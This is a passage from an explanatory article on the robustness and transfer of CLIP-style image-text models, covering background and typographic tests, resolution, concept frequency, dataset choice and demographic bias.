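| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Every model that the researchers tested lost accuracy on the hard group, including the supervised ones.

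| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, LAION-400M (used to build the test) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| Small CLIP, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| Large CLIP, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Large CLIP, OpenAI's data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| Large CLIP, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| Mid-sized vision transformer, supervised | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
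| Large ConvNeXt, supervised | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised models are more robust to these backgrounds. The advantage is modest among accurate models. Each of the three large CLIP models has a supervised counterpart with nearly the same accuracy on the easy photographs. On the hard photographs, the supervised model is level with CLIP in the first pair, 4.7 points ahead in the second and 1.6 points ahead in the third. These gaps are much smaller than CLIP's lead of tens of points on renditions.

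Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy. Among those trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-text pairs, the drop was 20.0 points for a mid-sized model, 16.0 for a large one and 10.6 for the largest. Training on five times as much data of the same kind helped little, presumably because a larger web collection contains just as high a share of polar bears on snow. The extra data cut the drop from 20.9 points to 20.0 for the mid-sized model and from 17.6 to 16.0 for the large one.

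Cleaner data helped more. The same two designs dropped 16.1 and 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B, which is strictly filtered, and 14.4 and 10.2 points when trained on DFN-2B. However, DFN's filter was trained partly on ImageNet, which may have given the models extra help with ImageNet's animal classes.

### Whether the background causes the errors

CounterAnimal repeats ImageNet-A's method with CLIP in place of ResNet-50, so it favours any model that does not share CLIP's mistakes. Wang, Lin and colleagues reply that they intended this, because a test of what CLIP has learned must start from CLIP's own behaviour. They also found the weakness in other CLIP models of the same size, where accuracy dropped 23.5 points for the one trained on OpenAI's data and 24.2 points for the one trained on LAION-2B. The model used to select the photographs dropped 30.2 points, of which 6 or 7 probably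 come only from that selection.

The reply shows that CLIP models share these failures, but the comparison with supervised models is still unfair because nobody selected the backgrounds on which supervised models do worst. CLIP might outperform them on a test built that way.

ImageNet-X labels ImageNet's validation images by what is unusual about them, such as the pose or the lighting, so it allows a comparison of CLIP and ImageNet models that does not depend on the errors of either. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models on it. On images marked for their background, both groups followed a similar trend. CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data did better on these images than those trained on LAION, so the training data matters here too.

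In November 2025, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, raised a different objection: a drop in accuracy on grass does not prove that the grass caused it. They developed a method for finding which part of an image led CLIP to its answer. The method groups the image's patches into clusters that CLIP represents similarly, hides one cluster at a time from the network, and measures how far the similarity to the text falls. If s is the original similarity and s<sub>k</sub> the similarity with cluster k hidden, the importance of that cluster is

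$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s-s_j)}$$

where K is the number of clusters. A separate program marks the animal's outline. If the important clusters lie mostly outside it, the researchers count the mistake as driven by the background.

A mid-sized CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of CounterAnimal's easy photographs and 46.6% of its hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of each group's photographs. Mistakes caused by the background therefore account for roughly a tenth of the gap in error rate between the groups. Most of the other mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Pose also differed between the groups, for example in the flamingo photographs.

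This is a serious problem for CounterAnimal, but the method may underestimate the background's influence. A model could attend mostly to a spotted cat's coat and still predict "cheetah" instead of "jaguar" because of the grass behind it. The method would then count the mistake as a confusion between similar animals.

### Eighteen models on edited backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a second test, COVAR, by changing the backgrounds of ImageNet images. They took 50 images from each of 33 classes and used an AI image editor to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. They then altered these 33,000 images in other ways, such as changing the viewpoint or the object's size or position, for a total of 396,000 images.

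The new backgrounds lowered a mid-sized CLIP model's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. The table shows five of the 18 tested models. The last two columns give the share of each model's mistakes that the background caused.

| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Accuracy, new viewpoints | Accuracy, new sizes | Background mistakes, new backgrounds | Background mistakes, new sizes |
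|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge CLIP, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 63.3% | 34.1% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 42.3% |
| Large CLIP, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| Largest CLIP, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| Large CLIP, OpenAI's data | 56.5% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.1% | 30.1% |

Changing the object's size lowered accuracy the most overall and roughly doubled the share of background mistakes, probably because a small object leaves more background in the picture. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much but hardly changed that share, so the models seem to have trouble with the unfamiliar angles themselves.

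SigLIP 2 was among the most accurate models, but it relied more on backgrounds than the CLIP models in the table, which a ranking by accuracy would not show. It made mistakes caused by the background on about 9% of the images with new backgrounds, compared with 7% for OpenAI's less accurate model.

COVAR includes no supervised models, so it cannot show whether web training makes background reliance worse. Its images are also edited, and part of the 23.8-point loss may come from flaws introduced by the editing.

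### When a background outweighs the animal

Wang, Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They use nearly the same simplified CLIP that Xue and colleagues had used to argue that detailed captions add robustness, but they let the background give a stronger signal than the animal. Let the animal's signal have strength 1 and the background's strength μ. Let p be the share of training images in which an animal appears on its usual background, σ how much the animal's signal varies within a class, and σ<sub>b</sub> how much the background's signal varies. On test images where the background points to the wrong class, the error rate is at least about

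$$1-\Phi(\kappa),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. If σ = 1 and p is close to 1, the numerator becomes negative once the background's signal is more than 1.5 times as strong as the animal's. The model is then wrong more often than right. With μ = 2 and σ<sub>b</sub> = 0.5, κ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least 66%.

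The two theories are therefore compatible. CLIP's loss favours the animal when the two signals are about equally strong, but it cannot overcome a background that is much easier to detect. Neither theory determines which case is typical of web photographs.

The researchers also ran an experiment with nine object classes, in which 80% of the training images in each class shared a background colour. They fine-tuned pre-trained CLIP models on these images with CLIP's own loss, using captions that named either the object alone or the object and its background colour. Neither kind of caption made the models clearly more robust to changes in colour than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. This counts against the idea that captions protect a model from spurious features, although the captions were simple templates.

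### Shape, pose and other visual factors

On ImageNet-X, Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than ImageNet models on six of ten visual factors: colour, shape, texture, objects that look larger or smaller than usual, and unusual subcategories of a class. CLIP models were less robust to unusual poses and to objects only partly in view. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reported the same pattern for 51 CLIP models. CLIP's weakness on poses is consistent with its large losses on COVAR's new viewpoints.

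CLIP models also rely more on shape than supervised models do. The standard test uses images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture.

| OpenAI CLIP model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on ImageNet in the usual way | Fine-tuned on ImageNet with a contrastive loss |
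|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of 32 pixels | 0.575 | 0.401 | 0.561 |
| Patches of 16 pixels | 0.473 | 0.345 | 0.448 |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels removed much of the shape bias, while fine-tuning on the same photographs with a contrastive loss preserved most of it. The drop in shape bias therefore seems to come more from the training method than from the photographs. It may partly explain why ordinary fine-tuning lowers accuracy on sketches, which have little texture. The second zero-shot model still followed texture slightly more often than shape, so CLIP's shape bias is high only relative to other models.

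Accuracy also does not measure whether a model's confidence is justified. Tu and colleagues found that some CLIP models, especially those trained on only 80 million LAION pairs, had less reliable probabilities than standard ImageNet models. After they adjusted each model's temperature on half of ImageNet's validation set, the CLIP models had more reliable probabilities than the standard models, even on shifted sets such as ImageNet-A.

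### Small and distorted images

ImageNet's photographs are fairly large and clear, unlike images of distant objects in security footage. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 image-text models from ten families on 15 datasets, including ImageNet and four of its variants. They shrank each image, enlarged it again to the size the model expects, and measured zero-shot accuracy. The table gives averages over the 15 datasets for three mid-sized models.

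| Model | 16 × 16 pixels | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 28.1% | 53.5% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| MetaCLIP | 23.4% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 68.5% | 69.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 24.8% | 49.8% | 63.6% | 68.3% | 70.4% |

The models lost only 1 or 2 points at 128 pixels, but 16 to 22 points at 32 pixels and more than 40 points at 16 pixels. MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP were almost equal at full resolution but differed by 6.5 points at 32 pixels.

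As with backgrounds, larger models lost less accuracy, and the quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B usually lost less accuracy than models trained on the larger LAION-2B, and SigLIP did worse than its 10 billion training pairs would suggest. Models designed for higher-resolution input were less robust, perhaps because a tiny image must be enlarged more to fit them. Many of the mistakes were reasonable, such as calling a vulture a bald eagle.

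Pathak and colleagues also found a flaw in judging robustness by the ratio of shifted to reference accuracy. One weak model scored 2.7% on a set of 100 aircraft types and 1%, the level of random guessing, at 16 pixels. Its ratio was 37%, among the highest of all, because it had almost nothing to lose. They therefore multiply the ratio by

$$1-e^{-200E^2}$$

where E is the model's original accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. For the weak model, E is 0.017 and the corrected score is about 2%. For a model far above chance, the correction has almost no effect.

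Wang, Jia and colleagues tested synthetic corruptions, including those of ImageNet-C. OpenAI's CLIP models were less accurate on them than supervised models of the same design, but they were also less accurate on ordinary photographs. After the researchers adjusted for that difference, the two groups had about the same effective robustness. CLIP's advantage on natural shifts therefore did not extend to these corruptions.

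Newer multimodal language models also have trouble with some distortions. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions about pictures. The drop in accuracy did not match how bad an image looks to a person. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered it by 8.1. The worst distortions, such as resampling or stretching the image, lowered the accuracy of individual models by 26 to 34 points. Removing the image altogether lowered it by 44 to 51 points, so the worst distortion took away more than half of the benefit of having the picture. These questions are not ImageNet classification, but careless resizing by an application could cause similar trouble there.

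### Misleading words in the picture

CLIP can read some of the text in an image, and it often classifies the image by that text rather than by the object. Wang, Jia and colleagues wrote the name of a randomly chosen wrong class in eight places on each ImageNet validation image.

| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy with wrong words | Answers that match the wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
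| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.1% | 68.7% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| Vision transformer, supervised | 84.2% | 80.1% | 0.02% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 66.9% | 45.6% | 25.1% |

The supervised models lost 4 to 7 points, presumably because the words cover part of the object, but they almost never chose the written class, while CLIP chose it for a quarter to two-fifths of the images. A larger CLIP ResNet chose it even more often, for 50.2% of images. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, so reading them would have helped CLIP during training. None of the standard shifted test sets measures this weakness.

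The April 2026 audit *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* also tested models on real photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached. SigLIP 2 was more robust than CLIP on these. Attention maps suggest that CLIP focuses on the words whatever the object is, while SigLIP 2 relies on them mainly when the object is unclear.

### Naturally hard and deliberately altered images

The same audit tested naturally hard photographs from ImageNet-A, where SigLIP 2 focused on the main object in cluttered scenes better than CLIP. It included generated pictures of ten kinds of animal in odd scenes, such as green dogs wearing clothes in fog. CLIP scored only 38.3% on these, although it had just ten classes to choose from. The researchers had searched for descriptions that produce images a classifier gets wrong, so this figure exaggerates how often CLIP would fail on unusual scenes in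 general.

Deliberately altered images cause the largest losses, even when the changes are nearly invisible. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such changes cut a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 44.4% to 1.1%. The starting accuracy was low because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset. Their defence, which trains the model on altered images, raised accuracy under the same changes to 22.7%. Supervised ImageNet models have the same weakness. Their accuracy fell to 22% or less, and often to almost zero, in the strongest tests by Wang, Jia and colleagues, which allowed changes eight times as large.

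## Accuracy on tasks far from ImageNet

Nearly all the tests described so far use ImageNet's classes. Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on many datasets with other classes, from dishes of food to tumour cells. The best zero-shot scores ranged from 99.4% on STL10, a set of ten everyday categories, to 21.9% on judging the distance to the nearest car.

### Twenty-seven datasets

For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe on each dataset's labels, using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP, which used none of those labels, beat this probe on 16 of 27 datasets. The table gives some of the wins and most of the losses, along with the accuracy of a probe on CLIP's features.

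| Dataset | Task | Zero-shot CLIP | Probe, ResNet-50 features | Probe, CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | Dishes | 93.8% | 71.3% | 95.9% |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 78.8% | 49.9% | 91.5% |
| UCF101 | Human actions in video | 76.9% | 71.2% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet | General objects | 76.2% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 88.3% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Flowers102 | Flower species | 78.3% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
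| PatchCamelyon | Tumours in lymph node tissue | 63.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| EuroSAT | Land use from satellites | 59.6% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 52.3% | 70.6% | 92.4% |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft variants | 37.2% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| CLEVRCounts | Counting objects | 24.8% | 43.0% | 60.3% |
| KITTI | Distance to the nearest car | 21.9% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Radford and colleagues note that the best supervised systems far outperform the baseline on most of these datasets, and they estimate that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more computing power to match them.

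The last column shows two kinds of failure. On satellite images, a probe trained on CLIP's features reaches 98.1%, so the features contain almost all the information needed. The zero-shot classifier fails because the text encoder's vectors for the class names do not match those features well. On counting and car distances, even a trained probe does poorly, so the image features lack much of the information needed.

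The same gap can also be measured in labelled images. For each dataset, the researchers estimated how many labelled images per class a probe on CLIP's features needs to match the zero-shot classifier. The median was 5.4 and the highest was 184. On EuroSAT and Flowers102, a probe trained on one image per class outperformed the zero-shot classifier.

A low zero-shot score does not always mean the model has a defect. Radford and colleagues doubt that tumour detection is a meaningful zero-shot test, because almost nobody could do it without first seeing examples. Low scores on counting objects or telling traffic signs apart are better evidence of a defect, since people without special training do both reliably.

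The researchers also compared CLIP with people on pet photographs. Five people sorted 3,669 pictures into 37 breeds of cat and dog without looking anything up. They averaged 54%, against 93.5% for CLIP. After seeing one example of each breed, they reached 76%, and almost all of the improvement came on pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP's accuracy falls when a probe trained on one or two examples per class replaces the classifier built from text, so it learns much less from a few examples than people do.

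### Why handwritten digits mattered

CLIP is 88% accurate on handwritten digits, which is worse than logistic regression on raw pixels. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, multiplies each pixel's brightness by a learned weight and adds up the results.

CLIP can read some kinds of text. A probe on CLIP's features judged whether sentences from film reviews, shown as images, were positive with 80.5% accuracy, about as well as a simple program given the words as text. But CLIP read only 51% of the house numbers in Google Street View photographs correctly. Printed words are common in web images, whereas a search of CLIP's training data found almost no images resembling MNIST's handwritten digits.

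Radford and colleagues conclude that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". They argue that it is naive to expect varied web data to cover every test image, since such data does not cover even a test as simple as MNIST.

### A test suite that grew up with the model

Radford and colleagues also warn against trusting their average over the 27 datasets, a collection they call "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP". The developers chose the datasets while building the model. Adding a dataset because the model has learned something interesting there makes the average too favourable, as does tuning prompts on the validation set.

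CLIP's linear-probe results show how much the choice of datasets matters. On a suite of 12 datasets that other researchers assembled before CLIP existed, the best CLIP model led the best earlier model by 2.6 points on average. On the larger suite of 27 datasets, it led by 5 points. The larger suite also reversed the order of SimCLRv2 and BiT-M, neither of which OpenAI built.

The older suite is not neutral either. It does not test reading, recognising actions or guessing where a photograph was taken, and its tasks overlap with ImageNet, which helps models trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues recommend a new benchmark designed specifically for zero-shot transfer.

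### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor

OpenAI published zero-shot scores for nine CLIP models, whose ImageNet accuracy ranges from 59.6% to 76.2%. If ImageNet accuracy measured general ability, models that score higher on ImageNet should also score higher on other tasks. The table gives this correlation across the nine models, calculated from the scores Radford and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
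|---|---|
| Food101 | 0.99 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.91 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.79 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.76 |
| PatchCamelyon (tumours) | 0.45 |
| CLEVRCounts (counting) | 0.18 |
| KITTI (distance to a car) | −0.64 |

With nine models, a correlation between about −0.67 and 0.67 could easily arise by chance, so the last three rows give no evidence of a relationship. On KITTI, the model with the lowest ImageNet accuracy scored 42.2% and the one with the highest scored 21.9%. The average error over 36 datasets fell smoothly as OpenAI made its ResNet models larger, but progress on individual tasks was very uneven.

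*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) examined the same question for supervised models. Earlier work had found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on 12 other datasets after further training. Fang et al. found that all 12 consisted of pictures from the web, often from keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much like ImageNet.

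They therefore chose six datasets of images collected for practical classification tasks. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on each dataset, from AlexNet to recent networks, and adjusted the training settings extensively for every model. The table covers the models with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. The slope is the number of points gained on the dataset for each extra point on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Task | Correlation | Slope |
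|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| APTOS 2019 | Eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Plant diseases | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | Land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A slope of 0.11 means that a model 10 points more accurate on ImageNet was only about one point more accurate on the wildlife photographs. On four of the six datasets, the difference was half a point or less.

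The line for EuroSAT may be flat because most models already scored above 99%, which left little room to improve. Scores on the eye scans could still improve, since extra training data and stronger image alterations raised them when a better ImageNet network had not. The small number of classes does not explain the flat lines either, because accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy.

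These results suggest that a model trained on enough of the web can do well on almost any dataset taken from it, but that its training data may not include anything like a microscope slide. OpenAI explained the MNIST result in a similar way. But the study fine-tuned its models on labelled images, so it measures how useful a network is as a starting point, not its zero-shot accuracy, which also depends on the class names.

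### Counting how often a concept appears

CLIP's uneven scores may reflect how often each subject appears in its training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this by counting. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from captions, and counted each one in several public training sets in three steps:

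1. They reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and built an index from each word to the captions that contain it. For a concept of several words, they kept the captions that contain all of them.
2. They ran an image-tagging model called RAM++ on every training image, with a description of each concept written by GPT-4. They set a high confidence threshold, which avoids false matches but misses some real ones.
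3. They counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched the concept.

The third step matters because captions are often unrelated to their pictures. A caption about a leopard in the snow contains both words of "snow leopard", but the tagging model should reject the picture if it shows an ordinary leopard. The caption and the image had no concept in common in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M. The researchers checked 200 pairs from each set by hand and found similar rates.

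They then compared the counts with zero-shot accuracy on 17 classification datasets. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10}(\text{count})$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points, b. If b is 9, raising accuracy on a concept by 18 points takes a hundred times as many examples. This is the "exponential data" of the title. The table gives average accuracy by number of examples for three models.

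| Count in the training data | Mid-sized CLIP, CC12M | Mid-sized CLIP, LAION-400M | Large CLIP, LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% | 76.7% |

The line is only approximate. For the large model, successive tenfold increases from the second row down added about 4, 5 and 9 points. In two smaller training sets, accuracy dipped for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", and to broad words such as "dog".

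### What the correlation does not prove

The first row of the table fits poorly with the claim in the paper's title. The large LAION model correctly classified 60.4% of images of concepts that the researchers counted zero times, slightly more than for concepts counted one to ten times. The tagging model may have missed many examples, in which case the counts for rare concepts are unreliable. Otherwise, CLIP can recognise some things without ever seeing a picture captioned with their name. The researchers left these concepts out of their main analysis because the counts were uncertain, but the overall trend held when they included them.

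A correlation also does not prove that more examples cause higher accuracy, because rare concepts are often harder to recognise. Many are bird species or aircraft variants that differ from similar ones in a small detail, and a person would confuse them too.

Two control experiments rule out some alternative explanations. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a cleaned version of LAION and found the same trend in a CLIP model trained on the rest. They also found it in a model trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions. But these experiments changed the whole training set. A more direct test would add pictures of randomly chosen rare concepts, then compare accuracy on those concepts with accuracy on rare concepts that received none.

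The closest evidence of that kind is Liu and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA-1.5, in which extra training on food improved accuracy most on food classes but also improved it on unrelated ones. The number of training examples of a concept is therefore probably not the only thing that affects accuracy on it.

### Learning from unbalanced data

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), Wen, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on an ImageNet class depended less on the number of training examples for that class in CLIP than in supervised models. The dependence was weaker still in CLIP models trained on more data. CLIP also favoured common classes less in its answers than supervised models did.

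Their explanation is the way CLIP trains. A supervised ImageNet model chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, so the common classes constantly compete with the rare ones. CLIP chooses only among the captions in its current batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 classes. CLIP therefore often trains on a picture of a rare object without competition from many of the common classes.

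Wen and colleagues trained supervised models to choose among a random subset of classes at each step. These models became less biased toward common classes, much like CLIP models trained on simple template captions. A subset of about 100 classes worked best on ImageNet-Captions. More descriptive captions improved CLIP's accuracy and reduced its dependence on class frequency.

The two studies are compatible. In the table above, mid-sized CLIP models gained about 31 points between the second row and the last when trained on CC12M, but only about 19 points when trained on LAION-400M, which is more than 30 times as large. The comparison is rough because the concepts in each row differ between the two training sets, but it agrees with the finding that frequency matters less as the data grows. Frequency still matters a good deal at 400 million pairs. Wen and colleagues also found that extremely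 unbalanced data made CLIP more biased toward common classes.

### A test set of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the A310 airliner. Half of these concepts had fewer than 100 matching image-text pairs in LAION-400M. The researchers collected 130,000 images from the web, using only results dated after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand.

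All 40 CLIP-type models tested scored 12 to 37 points lower on these images than on ImageNet, even though they had to choose among 290 names instead of 1,000. The table compares models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

| Model and training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| Large CLIP, OpenAI's data | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| Large CLIP, LAION-2B | 75.3% | 51.0% |
| Large CLIP, MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs | 76.2% | 52.8% |
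| Large CLIP, MetaCLIP's full data | 79.2% | 57.5% |
| Large CLIP, DataComp-1B | 79.2% | 63.0% |
| Largest SigLIP | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| Huge CLIP, DFN's data | 83.4% | 71.9% |

An ImageNet score leaves considerable doubt about how a model handles unusual subjects. The two models at 79.2% on ImageNet differ by 5.6 points on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!", and the two at 83.4% differ by 4.6. OpenAI's model is within a point of the next two on ImageNet but 6 to 7 points behind them on rare concepts. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 more points on "Let It Wag!", so the gap between the two scores shrinks as models improve.

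### Choosing training data with ImageNet in mind

Developers usually train on a limited number of pairs, and the frequency trend suggests how their choice of which pairs to keep can favour ImageNet. For the large LAION model, the trend is a gain of 9 points for ten times as many pictures, or about 2.7 points for twice as many. If the trend is causal, a filter that doubled the number of pictures for ImageNet's classes and halved it for everything else would raise ImageNet accuracy by about 2.7 points and lower accuracy on other subjects by the same amount.

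A filter can have this effect unintentionally. For example, DFN's filter was trained partly on ImageNet, so it may tend to keep images that resemble ImageNet's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did something similar on purpose when they selected the LAION images closest to the test sets.

An experiment by Radford and colleagues also distinguishes ImageNet accuracy from accuracy on other datasets. They trained one ResNet-50 version of CLIP on 15 million image-text pairs from Flickr, taken from the YFCC dataset, and another on an equally large sample of OpenAI's own data.

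| Zero-shot accuracy | YFCC | OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.3% | 27.6% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 19.9% | 4.5% |
| Flowers102 | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| UCF101 (actions) | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 3.8% | 10.9% |
| Average over all datasets | 29.6% | 30.0% |

Judged by ImageNet alone, the model trained on YFCC would look almost 4 points better than the one trained on OpenAI's data, but the two were equally good on average across datasets. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" suggests that Flickr photographers may like to post pictures of birds and flowers, while OpenAI's data may have contained more cars and pets.

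Filtering can raise accuracy on both ImageNet and rare concepts. A mid-sized CLIP model trained on DFN's data scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 56.6% on "Let It Wag!", compared with 73.5% and 52.9% for the same design trained on DataComp-1B. Both gains are about 0.15 on the logit scale, so DFN's advantage was no larger on ImageNet than on rare concepts. But "Let It Wag!" is not fully independent of ImageNet, because both include eggnog, ladle and letter opener as classes. It also contains no satellite images or tissue samples, where a filter that selects ImageNet-like photographs seems more likely to reduce accuracy.

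### People and places

Collecting more web data may not fill the gaps, because different web collections lack the same concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts in four training sets correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.97, although their makers had gathered and filtered them differently. The researchers expect models to do worse for communities that are poorly represented online.

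Accuracy was not measured by country or income. A fair test would use photographs of the same household objects from homes in many countries and at many income levels. Average ImageNet accuracy cannot show these differences, because a type of stove common in one region may be rare in both the training data and the test.

Radford and colleagues measured differences between groups of people using FairFace, a set of face photographs that its makers sorted into seven racial categories. When CLIP classified the race of the people in the photographs without training on the dataset, it was right for 58.3% of those labelled white and 91.3% of the others. A linear probe on CLIP's features scored 93.4% and 92.8% respectively, so the images contained the information needed to classify race. The zero-shot figure for white people may be low because captions rarely mention that a person is white.

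The choice of class names can also cause harm. When the researchers added crime-related and non-human categories to the list, CLIP put 14.4% of photographs of Black people into the non-human categories, compared with 5.5% for white people and none for East Asian people. It put 24.9% of photographs of white people into the crime-related categories, compared with 1.3% for East Asian people. Anyone can create such a classifier by typing a list of names, and they would not see these errors in its overall accuracy.

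### Medical and scientific images

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt also fine-tuned CLIP models on their six practical datasets, and the large model beat all the ImageNet models on four of them. Part of that advantage comes from its size, so they compared CLIP with ImageNet models of the same design. CLIP's web training data helped on the wildlife, protein and cassava datasets, but did not clearly help with eye scans, skin cancer or satellite images.

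In medicine, methods designed for the task often mattered more than the choice of general model. The eye-scan competition scored entries by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more heavily and is 1 for perfect agreement with the doctors and 0 for agreement by chance. With larger images, stronger data augmentation and more eye scans, a ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. The winning entry reached 0.936 by combining several models and using 88,702 scans from an earlier competition. In the protein competition, the winning entry used a single DenseNet121, an older network, with a training method suited to the task.

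A model's accuracy on other specialised datasets also predicts its accuracy on a given one better than ImageNet accuracy does. For each of the six datasets, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested whether a model's average score on the other five improved predictions based on its ImageNet accuracy. It did for every dataset except EuroSAT, where nearly all the models had close to a perfect score.
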